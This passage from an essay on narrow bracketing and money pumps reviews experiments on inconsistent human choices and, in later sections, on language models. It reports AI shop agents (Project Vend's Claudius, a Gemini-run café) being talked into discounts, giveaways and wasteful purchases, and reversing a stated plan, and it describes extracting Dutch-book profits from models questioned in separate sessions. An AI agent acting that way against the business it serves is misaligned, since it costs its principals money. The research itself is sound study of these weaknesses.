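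It also no longer protects anyone when the gambles are correlated. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate the Dutch-book theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in these terms: any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral can be offered a series of choices between correlated gambles in which their combined choice is dominated. Suppose someone thinks a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads is worth £45, and that a ticket that pays £100 if the same toss lands tails is also worth £45. Offered £46 or the heads ticket, they take the £46. They do the same when offered £46 or the tails ticket. They end up with £92, but the two tickets together would have paid £100 for certain.

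An agent that usually considers the total isn't completely safe either. Rabin and Weizsäcker describe partial narrow bracketing with a weight κ on the combined result and the rest on the separate ones:

U = κ·E[u(total)] + (1 − κ)·Σ E[u(part)].

At κ = 1 the agent evaluates everything jointly, and at κ = 0 it evaluates everything separately. Their Proposition 3 shows that if κ is below 1 and u is smooth, increasing and without constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of choices, each between a sure payment and a 50/50 gamble, will lead the agent to a dominated combination. The proposition sets no minimum for the loss, so an agent with κ near 1 might lose very little. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) consider people who group their sources of income and evaluate risk jointly only within each group. They find that coarser grouping makes dominated choices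 easier to avoid.

Like Gustafsson's pumps, these propositions show only that a bad pair of decisions is possible. Rabin and Weizsäcker acknowledge that they haven't explored whether such pairs arise naturally, or whether people seeking profit would want to create them and be able to. They correctly note that an agent facing enough varied decisions needs only one bad pair for its overall result to be dominated, but the loss may be as small as ten pence.

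### How often people choose the dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested the original pair of decisions on 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Each person saw one of four versions. In three versions, people made the two decisions separately, and the stakes were either small and real, equally small but hypothetical, or hypothetical and a hundred times larger. In the fourth, with small real stakes, people made a single choice among the four combinations, with the arithmetic already done. The experimenters had promised everyone a £22 fee the day before, partly so that participants would feel they were losing their own money.

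They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, 1,130 of whom faced hypothetical choices between gambles in dollars. The survey used the large version of the original pair and three new pairs. One drew on people's dislike of bets that could either win or lose money. In another, every combined result was a gain. The last had less convenient numbers, such as a loss of $1,550.

| Pair of decisions | Stakes | Average cost of the dominated combination | Share choosing it in two separate decisions | Share choosing it from a list of combinations |
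|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, London | small, real | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
| Original, London | small, hypothetical | £0.10 | 34% | – |
| Original, London | large, hypothetical | £10 | 54% | – |
| Original, US survey | large, hypothetical | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Gain-or-loss bet, US survey | large, hypothetical | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| All combined results gains, US survey | large, hypothetical | $50 | 50% | – |
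| Awkward numbers, US survey | large, hypothetical | $75 | 40% | 3% |

Real money made no significant difference at small stakes. Raising the hypothetical stakes made the dominated choice more common, though nobody tested large stakes with real money.

The last column matters most here because it shows that when people could see the combinations, almost nobody wanted the dominated one, either in the original pair or in the one with awkward numbers. Unlike the agent that is content with two separate accounts, these people ranked the totals, and they put A and D below B and C. Those who chose A and D therefore suffered a loss by their own ranking.

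The gain-or-loss bet is the exception. More than a quarter of people still chose the dominated combination when they saw both. They took an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even over an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say that narrow bracketing can't be the cause and that they have no good explanation.

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) argues that complexity can't explain why people avoid B and C, because that combination is about as complex as A and D, and in the paper's dollar version the two differ only by a sure ten cents. A model in which people dislike complexity but still combine their choices doesn't predict A and D.

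Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from the survey that people made about 89 per cent of the decisions with narrow brackets. That estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which is plainly false, but they also ran a check without that assumption, comparing two groups who faced the same 16 possible combinations split into separate decisions in different ways. People who evaluated their decisions jointly could account for at most 33 per cent of the choices, whatever their preferences, so long as they preferred more money to less. Mathematical skill didn't significantly protect people. Given the preferences that the survey implied, a typical respondent could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of choices.

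### Apples and oranges

In Tversky and Kahneman's design, choosing A and D shows that someone isn't evaluating the decisions jointly. No choice can show that someone isn't evaluating them separately, because a separate evaluator might choose any of the four combinations, depending on their attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that can rule out either kind of evaluation.

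They ran three, with about 100 people in each. Participants divided money between two risky assets, divided it between two strangers, or bought imaginary apples and oranges. Each person made five decisions, some of which had two parts, and their payment depended on the total from both parts. In the shopping experiment the payment in dollars was

(2/5)·(√apples + √oranges)²,

which rewards having a mixture. Participants had a table of payments, so they didn't need to work this out.

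In one decision, they filled a single basket from two budgets, with 30 tokens to spend at a shop where apples and oranges each cost 3, and 24 tokens at a shop where an apple cost 3 and an orange cost 2. Someone who treats each shop as a separate problem buys 5 apples and 5 oranges at the first, and 4 apples and 6 oranges at the second, for a total of 9 apples and 11 oranges, worth $15.96. Someone who considers the total buys only apples at the first shop and only oranges at the second, and gets 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56. The first shopper gets one fewer of each fruit for the same tokens, even though no trader is involved.

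Allowing for small errors, Ellis and Freeman found that 40–43 per cent of people in each of the three experiments behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16 per cent with joint evaluation. When they assigned each person to the best-fitting model, taking into account how wide a range of behavior each model allows, they classified 74 per cent as narrow bracketers, 13 per cent as joint evaluators and 6 per cent as in between. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than joint evaluators from the two-part decisions.

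In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to look at both parts before choosing. More people looked, but few more chose jointly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen all the information they needed and still didn't use it. So failing to notice the other decision doesn't fully explain the loss.

There are reasons not to treat narrow bracketing as a fixed trait. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) points out that Ellis and Freeman's test assumes people maximize something without random error, so some of those who failed the test for narrow bracketing may have chosen inconsistently within a single part. The true share of narrow bracketers would then be higher. But *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* reports an experiment in which the share depended heavily on why a person's price for a bundle varied. When the variation came from different amounts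 of money, 50.3 per cent of people were classified as narrow bracketers and 14.6 per cent as joint evaluators. When it came from violations of expected utility theory, the figures were 13.6 and 46.3 per cent. People also don't always trade two contexts against each other when they can. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing*, the experimenters paid people by instant bank transfer so that they could easily arbitrage between the experiment's interest rates and the market's, but the evidence was that they didn't.

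### Joint evaluation without agreement

The narrow bracketers among the fruit shoppers lost money because they applied the payment formula to each shop's fruit separately instead of to the whole basket. Telling them to have the same preferences everywhere would not have helped, because the same formula already applied at both shops. They needed joint evaluation, which means choosing among combinations of purchases by the combined result.

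Under joint evaluation, an agent can still want different things in different contexts. Suppose someone enjoys coffee more at the office than at home. The first, second and third cups of the day are worth £3, £2 and £1 to them at the office, and £1.50, 80p and 40p at home. They have three coffee pods, which they can use in either place. Their best plan is to drink two cups at the office and one at home, worth £6.50 in total. If they gave up a pod, they would lose the £1.50 cup at home, so they won't sell one for less than £1.50. A fourth pod would give them a third cup at the office, so they won't pay more than £1 for one. These limits are the same in both places, so a trader can't profit by buying from them in one and selling to them in the other. Only the prices they put on a pod have to agree across the two places, and they do because the person can carry pods between them.

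An agent that finds joint evaluation too much effort can also protect itself by fixing one exchange rate and using it in every context, for any quantity and with no allowance for risk. Ellis and Freeman prove that, in their setting, separate and joint evaluation can agree on every choice only if preferences are linear in this way. So exploitation could in principle push an agent that can't combine its choices towards uniform preferences. But the agent would have to give up more than the differences between contexts, since its tenth orange would have to be worth as much to it as its first. If the coffee drinker valued every pod at £1.25, the trader would get nothing from them, but they would also have no reason to save any pods for the office. They might drink all three at home and get coffee worth £2.70 by their old tastes, instead of £6.50.

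## Adversaries who deal with the agent in more than one context

If an agent's exchange rates differ between two contexts, it loses nothing from the difference until something combines its choices. In the classic arguments, another person combines them deliberately. Whether to expect this in practice depends on how hard it is to exploit someone this way and on what people do once they start losing.

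### What an adversary needs

The agent in the earlier example values one X at 3 Y in context A and at 1 Y in context B. An adversary needs four things to profit from this difference.

- **Access to both contexts.** The adversary has to trade with the agent in each context, or work with someone who does. A shopkeeper who meets the agent only in B can buy an X cheaply but can't sell it back at the higher price.
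- **Knowledge of the exchange rates.** The adversary has to know where the agent values X more, and roughly by how much. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. The bookie needs no inside information about the race, but does need to know which bets the agent would take.
- **A gap worth the cost.** The difference between the rates has to exceed the cost of buying in one context and selling in the other.
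- **An agent that keeps trading.** If the agent notices the pattern, or simply dislikes the adversary, it can refuse.

The dean in Gustafsson's story knows the professor's preferences from the start. A real adversary would have to discover them. Suppose that this costs s, that each round trip of buying and selling costs k, and that the agent accepts n round trips before it refuses. The adversary's profit is then at most

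n(r_A − r_B − k) − s.

With rates of 3 and 1 and a trading cost of 1 Y, each round trip brings in at most 1 Y. If it costs 50 Y to discover the rates, the adversary needs more than 50 round trips to make a profit. An adversary who has done this calculation won't try to exploit an agent that refuses to trade after the third round trip, although the agent's preferences are as inconsistent as before.

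People often defend inconsistent preferences by saying that they would notice the exploitation after a round or two and stop dealing with the trader. The usual reply is that many traders could each take a little, so that over the years the agent could lose a great deal even if no one cheated it twice. This kind of exploitation works best if the traders share what they know, because otherwise each has to discover the inconsistency on their own. Information about a language model would spread easily. One trained model can serve millions of customers, so a trick that works in one conversation is likely to work in others.

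The reply explains how an agent might keep losing, but not why it would respond by making its preferences agree. An agent that lost money to traders could become more careful with traders and leave everything else as it was. Someone who learns to bargain hard over cars has no obvious reason to become equally strict about lateness at work and at home. The agent also has a reason not to make its preferences agree, since it would have to give up at least one of its rankings. We need experiments to find out whether caution learned in one context spreads to others.

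### The search for real money pumps

The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for people who had lost money through inconsistency. They searched a database of research articles for "money pump" and "Dutch book", each combined with "transitivity" and "intransitivity". They checked every title and abstract, and read the full article if there was any sign that it tested the risk on real people. None of the 107 articles they found showed anyone being continually exploited because of intransitive choices among three or more options.

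They ran similar searches for other kinds of inconsistency. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, which the next part of this section explains, four measured whether the reversals left people worse off. None of 200 publications on another inconsistency, in which adding a third option changes someone's preference between the first two, showed that it did. The only evidence on choices that change with the wording, as in the disease experiment, was indirect. It came from negotiation experiments with business students, whose settlements could affect their course grades.

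In October 2011 Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar pattern with real payoffs, but nobody had tested whether people would keep betting this way against someone who exploited it.

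Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result. The search terms also weren't aimed at narrow bracketing, which cost people real money in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment.

The empty search is therefore modest evidence that people seldom become money pumps, since authors who write about money pumps would have had good reason to mention a real one. But it is no evidence against the idea that exploitation makes people consistent. If people change their preferences after losing twice, they don't stay inconsistent long enough for anyone to find them being exploited continually. To test that idea, someone has to exploit people and watch what they do next.

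### Choosing one lottery and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals give experimenters a way to do this. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets:

- the *P bet*, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- the *$ bet*, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The P bet, which has a high probability of winning, and the $ bet, which has a larger prize, are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

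We can treat choosing and pricing as two contexts. People can tell the two tasks apart, and they rank the same bets differently in each. Tickets and money move freely between the tasks, and the same person ends up with the combined result. The difference in rankings therefore meets all the conditions for an inconsistency that could cost someone money.

Arkes and colleagues show how. Suppose someone with $2 chooses lottery A over lottery B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5.

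1. They buy B for $5, which leaves them $3 in debt.
2. They swap B for A, because they prefer A.
3. They sell A for $3, which pays off the debt.

They now have no ticket and no money. Each time the trades are repeated, they lose the difference between the two prices. The example assumes they will buy B at the price they named for selling it. An experimenter can make people trade at the prices they state, but a trader outside the laboratory has to find someone willing to pay.

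The four studies that Arkes and colleagues found all exposed people to trades of this kind, known as arbitrage. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published the first in 1985, and Chu and Chu published the second in 1990. Two papers by economists followed, *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) and *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007). The table gives the results as the review reports them.

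| Study | Amount of arbitrage | Reversals before | Reversals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | repeated trades | already infrequent | no fewer, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, limited trading | at most two transactions | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, unlimited trading | three transactions | 55 | 1 |
| Cherry and colleagues | nine rounds | 33% of choices | about half that rate after three rounds, below 5% after nine |
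| Cherry and Shogren | three rounds | 54 participants in the study | gone in all but 2 participants |

The 1985 result fits with the others, although it looks like an exception. A reversal costs the difference between the two prices, so a lower cost means that people had moved their prices closer together. A 39 per cent cut would reduce the $2 loss in the example to $1.22. Outside the laboratory, a partial repair like this might make the gap smaller than the cost of trading.

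These experiments are good evidence that exploitation can quickly make people more consistent. But the experimenters easily met every requirement listed for an adversary. They ran both tasks, and participants told them their prices. Losses also followed soon after the choices that caused them, so people could see what had gone wrong.

That is a problem for the reply about many traders who each take a little. The traders could keep exploiting the agent because small losses spread over years and among strangers would be harder to notice. For the same reason, the agent would learn less from those losses than participants did from three rounds in a laboratory, so it would be less likely to change its preferences.

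### Whether the lesson spreads

Cherry and colleagues tested whether people who learn consistency in one setting apply it in another. In one setting, market-like discipline made preference reversals cost people money. In the other, people valued lotteries without that discipline. If people had learned only to be careful where someone was exploiting them, they would have kept reversing their preferences in the second setting.

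Instead, the consistency carried over to the second setting, which Cherry and colleagues call a rationality spillover. This happened even when the choices there were hypothetical and the lotteries concerned the environment. It is the best evidence in the four studies that an adversary can change how someone behaves in a context the adversary never enters. It also partly answers the question of why caution learned in markets should affect anything else.

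According to Cherry and colleagues, people became consistent by lowering their stated prices for buying and selling the riskier lotteries, while keeping their order of preference between the lotteries. They could have stopped the losses in other ways. In the example with tickets A and B, three different changes work equally well.

| Repair | Ticket chosen | Price of A | Price of B | Loss per round |
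|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | $3 | $5 | $2 |
| lower the price of B | A | $3 | $3 | none |
| raise the price of A | A | $5 | $5 | none |
| choose B instead | B | $3 | $5 | none |

The threat of exploitation gives the person a reason to remove the conflict but doesn't determine which preference should change. If a machine valued something highly in one context and hardly at all in another, we couldn't tell from its exploitability which valuation it would keep, or whether it would adopt one in between.

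People probably changed their prices because they held them less firmly than their choices. Most people have little practice at pricing lotteries, and a large prize can easily raise their estimates. If so, the participants corrected a mistake without giving up anything they wanted. The argument about agreement across contexts requires a much harder change. An agent that truly wants different things in two contexts would have to stop wanting one of them, or at least want it less.

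The two settings also had a lot in common, since people in both chose between lotteries and priced them. Someone who learned in one setting that they priced long shots too high could use that lesson in the other. No such lesson would carry over from a lottery market to how a manager treats lateness.

The spillover shows that each person's choices became consistent with their pricing in both settings, but not that their preferences came to agree between the two. Someone could stop reversing their preferences in both settings and still value money, risk or the environment differently in each. A forecast that an agent will pursue the same goal everywhere requires agreement across settings, so this result is not enough to support it.

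In the 2007 experiment, three rounds of arbitrage were enough for 52 of 54 participants, so the fast learning in the earlier studies was probably not a fluke. But other kinds of reversal remain untested. For example, people often value two items differently when they see them side by side than when they see each alone. Arkes and colleagues knew of no study that measured what people lose because of this or whether it persists under arbitrage.

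### Betting against language models

An adversary can learn a language model's exchange rates much more easily than a person's, because the adversary can ask the model thousands of questions. If each question comes in a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers and can't detect a pattern.

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) applied the classic arguments directly to such models, constructing Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive rankings. They also proposed repairing the answers after the model had produced them, which can protect whoever uses the answers without changing anything inside the model. The economist Andrews (2026) describes their work in *Revealed Rationality*.

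To measure how much a bettor could win, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns. Let p_i be the probability that a model gives to event i, and let b_i be the amount that the bettor stakes on it, with a negative number for a bet against. Let M_ij equal 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee, per dollar staked, is

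max_b min_j Σ b_i(M_ij − p_i), where Σ|b_i| ≤ 1.

The minimum selects the worst outcome for the bettor, and the maximum selects the bets whose worst outcome is best for the bettor. If the result is zero, the model's probabilities are coherent.

In one example, a model gave a 40 per cent chance that a return would be 0 to 1 standard deviations below zero, and a 38.33 per cent chance that it would be 0 to 1 above. Those add up to 78.33 per cent, but the model gave 81.67 per cent for the two ranges together. A bettor who puts a third of each dollar on each separate range, and a third against the combined one, makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

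Andrews and Sarkar asked each model 14 related questions, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit per $100 staked ranged from 21 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to $19.94 against Mistral Small 3.2. A trading charge of half a cent per dollar would make GPT-OSS-120B unprofitable to bet against in 85 of the 100 cases, but trading costs would hardly matter against Mistral Small 3.2. The bets were only a way of measuring incoherence, and no model lost any money.

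Random variation doesn't explain much of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, so a bettor could rely on its mistakes. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions at once, the bettor's profit almost vanished.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and other news. They checked three rules:

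- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of a complete set of exclusive possibilities should add up to one.
- A film shouldn't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent on a review site than to score at least 90.

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule. When the questions came in separate chats, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to a Dutch book in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting set of beliefs shared across their conversations.

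This fits Goldstein's argument that people can exploit a model by questioning it in separate conversations. But separate conversations are not always separate contexts. In these experiments only the question changed, not the kind of situation, so the model's answers did not conflict because it held different beliefs in different kinds of situations. To find that kind of disagreement, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions in two different settings and bet on the difference between the answers.

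Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. That makes sense if the aim is to judge whether the model is rational, but an adversary has no reason to stick to one role. If a company used one model as both a cautious insurer and an optimistic salesperson, and paid for the bets they both made, a bettor could profit from any sufficiently large difference between their probabilities.

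Small changes in setting can affect a model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as one about having had coffee that morning. Most of the remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. They calculated each profit using only answers to questions with the same remark. Someone who could also combine answers from different settings would do at least as well, because having more bets available never lowers the guaranteed profit.

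Cycles like the professor's may be harder to find. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with choices designed to reveal intransitive preferences in people. The models mostly satisfied transitivity, and the violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. An adversary who finds no cycle within one setting might still find that the agent's exchange rates differ between two settings.

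### Shops run by AI

Some AI agents have lost real money to their customers. We can distinguish two causes by looking at each trade separately. If the agent's preferences conflict across contexts, each trade is acceptable at the exchange rates it uses in that context, and only the combination leaves it worse off. If the agent is gullible, someone can talk it into a trade that is bad on its own.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company let versions of its Claude model run a small shop for its staff. In the first phase, the shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over Slack. Anthropic reports that staff persuaded it to hand out many discount codes and to give away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Those losses came from gullibility, since giving away a cube is a loss whatever the shop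 does elsewhere.

Claudius's largest losses came from metal cubes that it bought from a wholesaler and sold to staff for less than it had paid. Anthropic says that Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so it probably hadn't checked what the cubes cost. These trades look more like those of the agent that values X at 3 Y in one context and 1 Y in another, with the shop's bank balance as the link, but Claudius probably didn't value a cube less when selling than when buying. In the second phase, Anthropic made sure that Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, including when it was selling.

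What Claudius said when discussing strategy also differed from what it did when serving customers. An employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Still, nobody made money by trading with it in both situations. The discounts would have cost the shop just as much if the conversation about strategy had never happened.

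The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

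Staff also tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price. Anthropic calls this an arbitrage opportunity, but the buyer would be exploiting a difference between Claudius's price and the market price. This could happen whenever Claudius set one price too low, even if its preferences agreed across contexts.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal had even more success when they tested the shopkeeper in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Wilkins reports in Futurism that the experiment ended after three weeks. Here too, the agent lost by agreeing to bad deals, and the journalists did not need to find two exchange rates and trade between them.

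Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, so that Claudius made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The shop's owner lost money, but if Anthropic is right, Claudius may have cared more about pleasing customers than about profit, and so may have got what it preferred. Making its preferences agree across contexts would not have helped the owner, because a shopkeeper that was equally generous everywhere would have lost even more.

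An agent can also waste money without any adversary. Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month, the café had spent over $16,000 and brought in $5,700 in sales. The agent's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time. The agent paid for all the orders from one budget but placed each of them without considering the rest.

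All these agents ran on models that newer ones have overtaken, so current models might do better, but the customers' methods are still informative. The customers had access to the agent, plenty of time and a reason to look for weaknesses, and they mostly got what they wanted by asking for it. As long as that works, an adversary has little reason to work out an agent's exchange rates. Trading between contexts becomes more attractive once agents refuse bad deals so well that the only profitable trades left are ones that look fair on their own.

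## Competition and markets

Each adversary described so far was the only one trading with the agent. In a market, other traders can see the same difference in the agent's exchange rates, so they have to outbid one another to profit from it.

In a competitive market, traders could exploit an inconsistent agent, the agent could learn to be consistent, or it could lose so much that it no longer matters. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes two ways economists use money pumps to rule out certain preferences. Some argue that exploited consumers will go bankrupt and so play little part in the economy. Others argue that we rarely see people trade themselves into poverty, so few people can have preferences that would make them do it. Both arguments assume that traders would exploit such people, and Laibson's work gives reasons to doubt this.

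### Why rivals remove the profit

If an agent values one X at 3 Y in context A and at 1 Y in context B, a trader without rivals can buy its X in B for 1.1 Y and sell it back in A for 2.9 Y. A second trader could offer 1.3 Y in B, charge 2.7 Y in A, and still make 1.4 Y. The two could keep offering the agent better prices until both buy and sell at about the same price, say 2 Y. The agent would still sell its X in B and buy it back in A, but it would end up with its X and all of its Y, so neither trader would profit even though its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

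Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone does what seems best to them and supply equals demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she had at the start. Their economy lasts for several periods, and no single trader controls prices. The result holds even if what a consumer wants changes from one period to the next, and she can have any belief, right or wrong, about what she will do later. It does require her preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the value of what she consumes in one period doesn't depend on what she consumes in another.

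Laibson illustrates this with a consumer called Naif, who has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats, then on day 1 she wants to maximize

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

and on day 2 she wants to maximize

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1, she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight. When day 2 comes, she gives it twice the weight of day 3, so her exchange rate between the same two goods has doubled. On day 1, she wrongly expects to keep weighting the two days equally.

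A trader without rivals can exploit her in two steps:

1. On day 1, the trader offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units in exchange for her 3, 2 and 1. The total is smaller, but she likes having equal amounts on the last two days, so she finds the offer just as good and accepts.
2. On day 2, the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 units for her remaining 1.46 and 1.46. She now cares more about day 2, so she accepts again.

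She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units, less food on every day than she had at the start. The trader has gained a third of a unit.

Now suppose many traders compete, and a unit of food has the same price whichever day it is for. Naif's food is worth 6 units. On day 1, she trades it for her ideal plan of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. On day 2, she swaps half a unit of day 3's food for half a unit of day 2's, which leaves her with 3, 2 and 1 again.

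The first offer from the trader without rivals took 0.17 units from her. A competitor could have made a slightly better offer and still gained, and this bidding stops only when traders give her food with the same market value as the food they take. However many such trades she makes, her food for the three days is worth what it was at the start. She therefore can't end up with less on every day, because that food would be worth less. This result also requires food for day 2 to have the same price in terms of food for day 3 on both days. Traders who expected that price to change would buy on one day and sell on the other until the difference disappeared.

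*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that a consumer whose tastes change is generally open to a Dutch book, and proposes a different condition that protects her in a market even if her preferences aren't time-separable. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that a competitive equilibrium may not exist when preferences change over time, and without one the theorem offers no protection.

### Losses that competition leaves in place

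Naif would have been safe even from the trader without rivals if she had foreseen her choice on day 2. She would have known that she would split any food for the last two days in a ratio of two to one, so the trader could not have profited from any offer that she preferred to her original 3, 2 and 1.

Foresight matters more when trading is costly. Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of the same paper, concludes that with transaction costs Dutch books are plausible only if people have mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior. Yariv and Laibson infer that markets can filter out inconsistent preferences only if those beliefs are wrong enough. Suppose each trade costs Naif 0.02 units. She pays once to make her plan more even and again to undo the change, and ends up with 2.99, 1.98 and 0.99. If she had known that she would undo the first trade, she wouldn't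 have paid for it. An agent whose preferences differ between the office and home could therefore avoid this kind of loss without making those preferences agree, by predicting at the office what it will choose at home.

But avoiding a Dutch book doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, which are also worth 6. By the same two trades, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. By her preferences on day 1, this is worse than what she started with. On day 2, she has as much to eat as she would have had without trading, but less to look forward to, and on day 3 she has less to eat. Laibson points out that someone who foresaw this would still end up with 3, 2 and 1, unless she could buy a contract on day 1 that nobody would later help her to escape.

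The agent is worse off by her own standards, which gives her a reason to make her preferences agree. But her food had the same market value throughout, so no exploiter has made her poorer, and a rival who started with the same wealth wouldn't have gained on her.

For competition to protect people, sellers must also offer the same good. Laibson imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. As long as farms compete, this person pays the same price as everyone else. But if this person thinks only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge them far more.

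People who overlook part of a price can lose money even when many firms compete. Laibson found a printer on sale for $29.99 whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years for someone printing 500 pages a month. He also cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought the printer.

In a model of banking that Laibson developed with Xavier Gabaix, such costs persist under competition. Suppose that an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, and that half of its customers fail to foresee $80 in extra charges. Competition pushes the price of an account down to $60, at which the bank just breaks even. The customers who didn't foresee the charges pay $140. The others pay $60 and avoid the charges with, say, $10 worth of effort. If a rival bank explained all this and offered accounts at a flat $100, the customers who understood would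 do better to stay where they were. The bank makes no profit, but half of its customers overpay and so subsidize the other half. This resembles narrow bracketing, since customers compare prices in one context and run up charges in another, and pay for both from the same budget. It isn't a Dutch book, because everyone gets an account for their money.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, describe a mistake that a market can exploit directly. Their agents decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at someone who already has one, and they buy if that person did well. If a ticket costs £5 and pays £6 half the time, it is worth £3 on average, but half of the people who check will see someone who made a profit, and will buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such agents can also lose money by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value. Unlike Laibson and Yariv's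 consumers, who can be wrong about their own future choices, these agents are wrong about what they are buying, so making their preferences agree across contexts wouldn't help them.

### What people learn from trading

Experimenters have made people more consistent by repeatedly drawing them into trades that lose them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that ordinary markets have the same effect. They argue that most people meet obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks, and protect themselves from those with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

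People in a market also lose money from only some of their mistakes. Suppose someone values a ticket at £5 but bids £8 in an auction where another person's bid sets the price. If the price is £10, they don't get the ticket, and if it is £4, they get it for less than its value to them. They lose only if the price is between £5 and £8, so they could overbid many times without noticing the mistake. In Loomes and colleagues' experiment, repeated auctions narrowed the gap between people's buying and selling prices but didn't get rid of preference reversals.

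Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that people can also overcorrect. Some experience of repeated auctions removed the usual reversal, in which people choose the safer P bet but put a higher price on the riskier $ bet. With more experience, people began to choose the $ bet but put a higher price on the P bet.

Braga and colleagues found strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad results. This could explain the new reversal, because the $ bet usually loses, so people who kept playing it would keep lowering their price. They found little evidence that people moved their bids towards earlier market prices. Tufano (2008) did find this effect in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, using an experiment designed so that earlier prices had no bearing on what the good was worth to each bidder.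 Neither habit would reliably stop once a person's prices matched their choices.

A field experiment with children provides better evidence that trading makes people consistent. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) tested 277 people aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall hosting a show for sports card traders. Each participant made 11 choices among combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips, and List and Millimet counted how often the choices implied contradictory preferences. Of those who already traded cards, 66 per cent were fully consistent, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

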